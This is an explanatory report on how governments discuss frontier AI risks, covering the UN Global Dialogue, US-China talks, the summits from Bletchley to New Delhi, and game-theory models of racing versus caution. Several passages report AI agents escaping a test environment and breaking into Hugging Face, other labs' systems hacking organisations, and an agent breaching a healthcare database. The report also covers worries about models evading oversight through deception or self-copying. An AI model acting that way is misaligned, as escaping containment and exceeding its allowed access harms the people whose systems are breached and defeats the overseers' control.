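# International dialogue on frontier AI risks: how governments talk, warn each other and draw on scientists

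## Why governments talk about frontier AI risks, and what a dialogue can do

In international dialogue on frontier AI risks, governments meet, exchange information and take scientific advice about those risks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those that developers are about to build. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarising medical research, so people can also use it to cause many kinds of harm. Nearly all the developers at the frontier work in the United States or China, as Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the United Nations talks on AI, pointed out in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Their systems also affect other countries. Governments began holding summits on frontier AI risks in 2023. By November 2026 they were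 also meeting at the United Nations and in smaller groups, and Washington and Beijing had opened direct talks.

### The dangers that cross borders

Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a power grid or designing a pathogen. An accident is a failure that nobody wanted, such as a false warning of an attack. Loss of control means that a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, or pursues an intended goal by means they forbade, and they cannot readily stop it.

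Experts group these risks differently. According to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Brian Tse, a specialist in AI governance, listed all three in a July 2025 talk and added a fourth, harm to society at large, such as disruption of the labour market. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, named misuse, loss of control and this "systemic" risk in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated, and called loss of control the most concerning. His colleague Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, preferred to group the risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, with no separate heading for loss of control. These differences matter because two governments that want to warn each other of "incidents" have to mean the same events by the word.

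In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out actions with little human supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents did this to complete a task they had been given, and OpenAI had not intended the attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own systems had hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. In September an OpenAI agent breached an Australian national healthcare database, as CNA reported in *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. These incidents were not misuse in the ordinary sense, because no malicious person ordered them.

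Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and surroundings that let it act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Confining an agent to a sealed test environment addresses only the last condition. Bengio worries that if capability keeps growing and nobody solves the problem of misaligned goals, some systems will almost certainly be clever enough to get through the defences.

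### Why one country's rules do not suffice

A company can train an AI system in one country, a customer can run it from a second, and it can harm a hospital in a third. The hospital's government may have no practical authority over the company or the customer. It may not even learn what happened, because most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, as Singapore's prime minister Lawrence Wong told other leaders in October 2026. Many governments also lack the staff and equipment to test a model themselves. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that international cooperation is needed because the risks cross borders and governments have uneven capacity to deal with them.

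Xiao describes another danger, which exists only between states. A technical failure in one country's AI system can look like a deliberate attack to another country, which may have little time or information to tell the two apart. If it retaliates, the accident becomes a security crisis. Domestic rules cannot remove this risk because the misreading happens in another country.

A fair objection is that if two countries host nearly all frontier developers, their national laws could cover most of the problem, and a dialogue among 193 states would add little. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, describes the American position in similar terms. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it chooses, so it has no incentive to bind them through international agreements. The objection has force as long as both countries do legislate and neither fears that the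 other will get ahead while its own companies are held back. It also assumes that the leading developers will stay concentrated in these two countries, and Xue expects that disruptive innovation could bring companies from other countries to the frontier.

### What a dialogue is, and what it is not

A dialogue mechanism is a standing arrangement for governments to meet or exchange messages on a subject, whether or not it has the power to make decisions. A standard is a shared specification for how to do something, such as testing whether a model can help build a weapon. Companies can adopt a standard voluntarily, or a law can make it compulsory. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. A regulator is a body with legal authority to demand documents from companies, order them to make changes or fine them.

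The arrangement that the United States and China announced in September 2026 belongs in the first category. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the White House describing its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". (The American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) At their November meeting in Shenzhen, the two presidents went a little further and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement on television, but no written statement from the talks included it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so neither side can hold the other to a text.

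Other governments want more than this. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders had endorsed at first count. It asks UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking that others keep their promises) and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) pointed out that the call is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. France joined later. Gill wants something more modest than a world regulator. Countries would share common terms, comparable tests and lessons from serious incidents, but each would be free to write its own rules.

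Talks also differ in who takes part. Official talks, or Track 1, take place between governments. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together experts who do not speak for their governments; diplomats call such a meeting Track 1.5 when officials join in a private capacity. The classic example of unofficial talks is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with about thirty scientists in a Nova Scotia village. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nearest counterpart for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

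Unofficial talks can get ahead of official ones because the participants don't commit their governments to anything. Chatham House, in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), argued that scientists can depoliticise the subject and reach a shared understanding of the science when governments are at odds. Xiao is less hopeful about how much this can achieve. She writes that experts already discuss many of the technical issues between the United States and China in such meetings, and that the main obstacles are political. She calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold the knowledge but governments hold the power to act on it.

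### Three tasks

Proposals for dialogue keep returning to the same three jobs.

Governments can exchange test methods, warnings and incident reports. Bessent expected the American and Chinese sides to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Wong proposed a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to report, then work out how to share the reports securely. He based the idea on civil aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes.

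Prevention and control means deciding in advance which dangers to stop, how to stop them and who is responsible. In September 2025, more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts asked for "clear and verifiable red lines", as Semafor reported in *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). A year later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested at a UN Security Council meeting that countries start with narrower agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

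Scientific advice gives governments a common account of what frontier AI systems can do. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), proposed that the UN's scientific panel and national regulators develop a shared testing framework, with common risk categories and thresholds for disclosure.

The jobs depend on one another. A rule that applies once a model can do a certain thing has no effect until scientists agree how to measure that ability and a developer or government reports the result.

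### When talk is enough: two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, helps separate problems that talk can solve from those it cannot. Suppose governments A and B can each either race or be cautious, meaning that they hold back a dangerous system until tests show it is safe. Each cell gives A's score first and then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In an assurance game, each side prefers caution if the other is cautious:

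| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 from caution and 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from caution and 2 from racing. Mutual caution and mutual racing are therefore both stable, but both governments are worse off if they race. Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being cautious, and treat the numbers as amounts. Caution then brings A 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Caution is better when *p* is above one half. Talk alone can be enough to make both governments choose caution if it raises each one's confidence in the other past that point.

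However, the talk has to be credible. A government that secretly plans to race also gains when the other side is cautious (3 instead of 2), so it also has a reason to promise caution. Steps that would put a lying government at a disadvantage, such as publishing test results or delaying a system at home, are more convincing than a communiqué.

In a prisoner's dilemma the top two values change places. Racing against a cautious rival is now the best outcome of all:

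| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, and a promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced.

Inspections can change these payoffs. Suppose inspectors discover a one-sided breach with probability *q*, and discovery lowers the offender's payoff by *c*. Racing against a cautious partner then has an expected payoff of 4 − *qc*, so caution is better when *qc* exceeds 1. With an even chance of discovery, the penalty must be larger than 2. If the penalty falls only on one-sided breaches, racing is still the better reply to a partner who races. Inspections therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an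 assurance game, in which the two governments still need to talk to reach the good outcome. Repetition can help in a similar way, because a government may be cautious now for fear of later retaliation, but only if the other side can see what it did.

Sources differ on which table describes the United States and China. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy sees the major powers beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks (*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, 2026), which fits the assurance game. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes, which suggests a bad version of the dilemma. The answer probably varies with the subject. Neither government gains if a terrorist group uses the other's AI to make a pathogen, so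 warnings about that should be comparatively easy to agree on. Agreeing on the pace of development is harder because each side believes that a lead is worth having. Beliefs matter as much as facts here. Xiao (2026), in a comment published by Fudan University, argued that describing AI as a race in itself puts speed above safety and weakens the incentive to share information about risks.

### Xue Lan's diagnosis

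On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Xue Lan, at a public meeting on Capitol Hill, whether the world had come together to address the threat from AI. Xue heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to China's State Council. He answered that governments had been trying, but their efforts were fragmented and not effective enough. His institute published the exchange in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

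He gave three reasons. The risks are uncertain, so people may not see them coming or understand how the systems behave. The technology changes much faster than governance does, which he calls the pacing problem. And geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design effective guardrails together.

Uncertainty means that governments may not know which of the two games they are playing. Because AI changes quickly, a rule they negotiate this year may describe last year's systems. Xue told his July interviewer that lawmaking tends to lag because it has to be rigorous and deliberate. Rivalry makes the payoffs more like those in the dilemma. More science could reduce the uncertainty, and quicker procedures could shorten the lag, but neither would make the US and Chinese governments trust each other.

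Xue proposed dropping the "inaccurate narrative" of a race and starting where interests overlap, with safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", he told Sanders. As an adviser to Beijing, Xue has his own reasons to reject the race narrative, since American politicians use it to justify export controls. His account of the obstacles has nevertheless held up well. Five months later the two governments established a dialogue, but earlier the same month US agencies had formally accused six Chinese firms of using the outputs of American models to copy them, as The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

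### The main forums, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: Chinese and Western scientists hold the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford, at Ditchley Park, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).
- November 2023: The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, produces a declaration that both the United States and China sign.
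- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI, their last for more than two years.
- May 2024: South Korea co-hosts the second AI summit, in Seoul.
- February 2025: Participants from over 100 countries attend the Paris summit, whose statement covers civil uses only, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).
- 2025: The UN launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel, as the World Economic Forum explained in *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025).
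- February 2026: More than 90 countries and organisations endorse voluntary principles in New Delhi, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).
- July 2026: The UN Dialogue, open to all member states, meets for the first time in Geneva.
- July 2026: In Shanghai, 29 countries sign the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
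- 23 September 2026: Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman brief a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council.
- 25 September 2026: The White House announces the US-China dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
- 28 October 2026: Finland and Norway host an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi discuss military AI in Shenzhen, a date that Rediff gives in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
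- 23 November 2026: At a special summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General asks governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

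## The United Nations dialogue open to every government

The UN Dialogue is the only standing forum on AI that every government may attend. It began with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to steer the technology), but left the details for later.

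Diplomats in New York then negotiated for several months, as CADE recounted in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The result was resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which contains the rules for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. No government insisted on a vote, including the American government, which has since become the main critic of the UN's role in governing AI.

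### What the resolution permits

The mandate excludes military AI, including autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. A June 2025 draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only in passing, while describing the Compact. By 17 July, the UN General Assembly's negotiators had rewritten the passage to limit the work of the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain, as the UN General Assembly's fourth revision shows, and the Assembly kept the new wording. Some risks that states share fall only partly within the mandate, such as the danger Xiao described, in which one country mistakes another's civilian AI failure for an attack.

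The Assembly named seven subjects for discussion:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, such as the computing power and skills that developing countries lack;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency about AI systems, accountability for what they do, and human oversight of them;
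- AI models, data and software that are open for others to use.

The list does not mention frontier AI by name, so delegates have to raise it under "safe, secure and trustworthy" or under human oversight. The Assembly also tied the whole list to development, with the stated aim that AI should serve the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets on poverty, health and similar matters) and close the digital divides between and within countries.

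The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a UN conference already taking place there. The Secretary-General has to staff it from existing resources, and donors may add contributions if they make them public. For each meeting, the President of the General Assembly appoints co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

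That summary is the only outcome document the UN General Assembly called for from the first meeting. It is the co-chairs' own account of what they heard. Governments do not negotiate it line by line, and it commits nobody. For the second meeting, the Assembly also asked the co-chairs to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". These understandings will feed into a review of the Compact in 2027, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues in its present form.

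### One yearly cycle

The UN launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, during the annual gathering of national leaders in New York. According to Sakshi Post's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance launched at United Nations*, Secretary-General António Guterres said it should help build safe systems, make countries' rules work together and encourage open innovation. The first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

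Consultations began in January 2026, some by region, some by theme and some online. Xue Lan spoke at one of them. He called risk governance and the promotion of development parts of "the same agenda", as his institute reported in *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026). Organisations and individuals also sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, by the count in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). (The ITU, or International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for digital technology and helped to run the meeting.)

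The co-chairs then grouped the seven subjects into four clusters and invited governments and other participants to apply to lead the discussions, as Digital Watch reported in *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. One cluster covered both safety and the compatibility of national rules. About a week before the meeting, the UN Panel published a preliminary report so that governments would all have the same evidence when they arrived.

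The meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The schedule in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside an hour of the first morning for the Panel's report, two hours for speeches by governments, and then an hour for companies, researchers and civil society. Thematic sessions filled the afternoon and the next morning, followed by more government speeches. The co-chairs reported more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service gave a higher count in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

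The session on safety lasted almost three hours, but the size of the meeting left each speaker little time. According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the moderator of the first panel had 25 minutes for five speakers and limited each answer to three minutes. The session's Costa Rican co-chair still made a concrete proposal. She wanted countries to agree on a minimum before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reports that other countries can read, and ways of testing models in many languages. Countries could recognize one another's tests and audits later.

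Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that has to follow many countries' rules, explained the difficulty with shared terms. His company had tried to use an AI model to match the requirements of one rulebook to those of another, but the model failed on identical words with different meanings. He said that "transparency" in the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) means that a developer can explain what its model does, while in the EU's AI Act it means that the company can produce evidence such as system logs. Ahmed concluded that somebody has to compare the rules at the level of individual controls, two or three steps below the general principles. Diplomats are unlikely to manage that in two days, but they could ask technical bodies to do it.

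### What the co-chairs wrote about frontier risks

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduced in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills still determine who can develop and govern AI. The third is that human rights, above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of a system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, which makes the UN a useful place to meet.

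None of the four points on which the co-chairs saw governments converge mentions frontier AI, loss of control, or the use of AI to build weapons. Speakers in Geneva did raise frontier systems. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety session with the Costa Rican minister. She recalled that Guterres had asked the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying them. The co-chairs also noted that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

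In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published by EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars reviewed the national statements and found the same gap. Many delegations wanted some coordination of rules, but the statements contained very little about where governments might meet to keep AI from endangering peace or security. Delegations also differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the largest bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. Access to the technology was the recurring theme.

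### Why governments put capacity first

The written submissions show a similar pattern, though the ITU reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first and that most of the other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

The consultation form asked respondents to tick up to four of seven subjects, so a group's first priority is presumably the one that most of its members ticked. The respondents chose to take part and are not a representative sample. They also meant different things by safety. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil-society submission, ranked "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" first and cited growing evidence of harm in the International AI Safety Report. *Written Submission on UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry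 Association, a trade body, ticked the same box but not those for human rights, transparency or open models. A high rank for safety therefore does not show that most respondents were worried about frontier risks or wanted stricter rules.

In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked for agreed definitions of AI red lines, meaning behaviours or uses that governments would rule out altogether. Activists from developing countries can prioritise prohibitions while their governments prioritise computing power, so the split is not simply between rich and poor countries.

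The governments' choice makes sense given the position most of them are in. The Costa Rican co-chair told the safety session that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. 5G mobile networks covered 12 per cent of Africa's population, against 70 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. A health minister in a country with no frontier developer has no such company to regulate, but she can return from Geneva with training for her staff or access to a computing centre, which her government will count as a result.

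The case for capacity also rests on safety. The Costa Rican co-chair said, "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". Whoever owns the computers decides which risks to measure and in which languages, and models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. On this view, capacity comes first because a government without it cannot check a model's safety and has to rely on the developer's claims.

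The argument is sound for harms a country can examine at home, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in a local language, but it is weaker for frontier risks. Several years of training courses will not enable a small ministry to find out whether an unreleased model in California can help someone design a pathogen. The UN system also already does a lot of capacity-building. Officials at the second day's plenary counted 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body, according to the United Nations transcript *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Another forum devoted mainly to capacity-building would add less than one that took up the work other bodies leave out.

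### Can a forum that decides nothing matter?

Critics of the Dialogue point out that nearly all developers are in the United States and China, so a rule accepted only by the other 191 governments would not cover them. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) agreed with critics that the new UN bodies can set an agenda but cannot enforce it, and doubted that they could keep up with the technology. It also asked whether they could warn of an approaching AI catastrophe and broker the cooperation needed to stop it. The Dialogue could not do this by itself, because it meets for only two days a year.

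*The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, a 2026 commentary in PassBlue, argued that the UN's weakness is its absence from the places where companies build frontier AI, though it is present where people feel the effects. It proposed a small permanent unit for evaluating models, built from resources the UN already owns, such as its computing centre. Developers would extend to this unit the voluntary agreements they already honour with the British and American governments. The arrangement would be cheap and need no treaty, but it would depend entirely on the developers' goodwill, and perhaps on the US government's.

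Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution had drawn the opposite lesson before the Dialogue existed. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024) advised the UN to concentrate on access and capacity-building and leave the rest to the smaller, more agile networks that had formed around it, without setting itself above them. Judging by the co-chairs' four points, the first Dialogue came close to that division of labour, intentionally or not.

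Supporters answer that governments must agree on facts before they can agree on rules. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compared current AI policy to regulating road safety without crash tests or a shared definition of a car. She wanted the Geneva dialogue to connect existing scientific assessments, strengthen the institutes that test models and commit governments to open science. Her model was civil aviation, where governments founded a UN agency in 1944 that replaced differing national rules with a common framework, and accident rates fell steeply.

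The comparison supports her point about common standards but is less encouraging about the order of events, because the leading power in aviation supported common rules from the start. The United States convened the 1944 aviation conference, and it wanted common rules because its airliners had to land in other countries. An AI company can sell to customers abroad over the internet without asking for anything like landing rights, so its government has less to gain from common rules.

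Legitimacy is the other part of the reply. The Council on Foreign Relations explained in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue value the UN as the only platform on which all of them can shape global rules. It saw the same reasoning behind the talks on a UN tax convention. The United States walked out of those talks in February 2025, and the other countries carried on. A process that most governments regard as fair can evidently survive the departure of the most powerful one, although it cannot constrain the country that left.

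The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argued that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it harder for members to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. A forum without power could still affect American and Chinese companies through the other 191 states, which are their customers. If those states adopted common terms and test methods and wrote them into their own laws, developers would have to meet them to sell there. Companies in Infosys's position would welcome having one set of requirements instead of dozens. But such laws apply when a model goes on sale. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so a product law in Kenya or Brazil would not have covered them.

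### The American objection

The United States objects more to the UN's role in governing AI than to any particular rule. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that a good future with AI depends on the independence and sovereignty of nations, and that bureaucratic management would not achieve it. He repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. That month, the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the UN Panel's members, and the American delegate said that governing AI was not for the UN to dictate.

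This position rests on two claims. The first is that elected national governments, not an international body that answers to no electorate, should decide how their citizens and companies use a technology. The second is that central control would slow down a technology that people everywhere stand to benefit from. The position still allows for talks between governments, and Washington has since agreed to a direct dialogue with Beijing.

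"Centralised control" is the wrong description of the UN Dialogue, because the Assembly gave it no power to issue orders. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, also told the safety session that it was not a top-down platform. A defender of the American view could reply that such bodies tend to grow, as common understandings turn into standards, other countries put those standards into law, and American companies end up under rules that Washington never accepted. The worry has some basis, since the Dialogue's supporters draw some hope from roughly the same route through foreign markets. The organisers face a dilemma, because each step that would make the Dialogue more useful on frontier risks also gives the United States more reason to stay away.

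### The Security Council

The Security Council is the UN's other venue for the subject. Unlike the Dialogue, it has 15 members, can meet at short notice, can make decisions that bind all UN member states, and is not limited to civilian AI. Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman briefed it on 23 September 2026. Amodei's idea of a narrow ban on using AI to make biological weapons suited the Council better than the Dialogue in Geneva, since the Council regularly deals with weapons.

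A briefing produces no decision, however, and the United States and China, as permanent members of the Council, can each veto a resolution. The Council could therefore bind these two countries, which have nearly all the frontier developers, only if both agreed. The Dialogue faces the same limit. But if Washington and Beijing first reached an understanding of their own, the Council could act faster than the Dialogue, give the understanding legal force and extend it to all other countries.

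In a crisis, the Council would also need to know what had happened. The General Assembly gave neither the Dialogue nor the Panel the right to demand information from developers, so the Council would rely on what governments and companies chose to tell it.

### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors as its co-chairs on 16 October 2026, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the UN's official notice, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have the harder job of getting governments to agree on common understandings in time for the Compact's review in September 2027.

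Before the first meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed that the Dialogue work towards a roadmap, consisting of one framework document with annexes that governments could negotiate separately. The first pillar, on managing risks, would include a common way of evaluating frontier models, and the second would include fairer access to the technology. This would give governments that care mostly about computing power a reason to take part in the talks on testing, though it might not be enough to bring in the United States.

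Child protection looks like the easiest subject for a common understanding. Guterres gave it priority in his opening speech in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and the co-chairs listed it among their points of convergence. Agreement on frontier AI will be harder. By May, governments could probably agree on no more than the Costa Rican list of shared terms, risk categories and incident reports, and they would have to start the technical work well before they meet.

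## Forums with limited membership: the summits, the G7 and the organization in Shanghai

In New York, the next co-chairs of the UN Dialogue will need wording that 193 governments can accept. Organisers of smaller forums have fewer governments to satisfy and can choose which ones to invite. Since 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI at a series of summits held in different countries and in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose meetings the European Union also attends. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries created WAICO, a permanent organisation based in Shanghai.

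A rough calculation shows why the number of governments matters. Suppose that each government independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a draft, and that all of them must accept it. With *n* governments, the chance of agreement is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is about 70 per cent for seven governments, 24 per cent for 28, and one in 20,000 for 193. Real governments influence one another, and when one objects, diplomats weaken the text and try again. Large forums therefore do reach agreements, but usually weaker ones.

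A small forum can also offer its members benefits that outsiders don't get, such as access to a model, and can withdraw them from any member that breaks the rules. But governments that had no part in writing those rules have little reason to follow them, and may suspect the members of trying to keep them behind.

Which countries belong to a forum matters more than how many, though. A forum of just the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier developers, so a forum without them would cover almost none, even with a hundred members.

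### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government kept the first summit small. It brought together 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and it invited China over the objections of some politicians in the governing party. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

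All 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also recognised that developers might fail to keep a system in line with human intentions. They promised to identify shared risks and to base their national policies on evidence, but made no binding commitments. On the second day, a smaller group of allies, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before and after release.

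Two things outlived the meeting: the International AI Safety Report, which the participants commissioned, and the British government's institute for testing frontier models.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. The ministers' statement was the most specific text that the summits have produced on frontier risks. It covered models that could help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Before the next summit, the ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe unless developers took precautions. The summit also produced voluntary commitments by companies and an agreement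 to link the governments' AI institutes in a network.

France and India chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, and about sixty governments, including China's, signed its statement. They briefly praised the safety work of the earlier summits but focused on access to AI, market concentration, jobs and energy use, and did not address the thresholds. The main institution the summit produced was Current AI, a foundation that funds AI in the public interest.

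The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but would have made American agreement even less likely.

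Both countries signed again in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China. The Indian hosts got all three to sign by asking for very little. The signatories endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI in general terms and took note of several voluntary projects, among them a shared library of safety tools and benchmarks. They set no thresholds and accepted no duty to test or report. The Americans signed at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, which shows how little they thought they were conceding. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

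### Retreat or correction?

The shift towards economic opportunity is clear from the summits' texts and even their names, which went from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" to "AI Impact Summit". Observers disagree about what the shift means.

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the Paris and New Delhi summits as part of a wider Western move away from safety. The report also points out that the British and American AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names, and that the G7 issued a statement on AI for prosperity in June 2025. The Trump administration had revoked the previous president's order on AI safety and replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership. Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity for similar reasons.

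Others see the change as a correction. Bletchley had 28 countries and New Delhi about 90, and most of the newcomers worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. The Fudan report itself contains good evidence for this view. Brazil plans to invest about 4 billion US dollars in AI over four years, and India is building datasets in more than 22 of its languages. Neither government is copying a change of mood in the West, and India chaired or co-chaired both of the later summits. Defenders of the change can add that safety work has moved to specialists, since the British institute went on testing frontier models under its new name and the scientists kept publishing their report.

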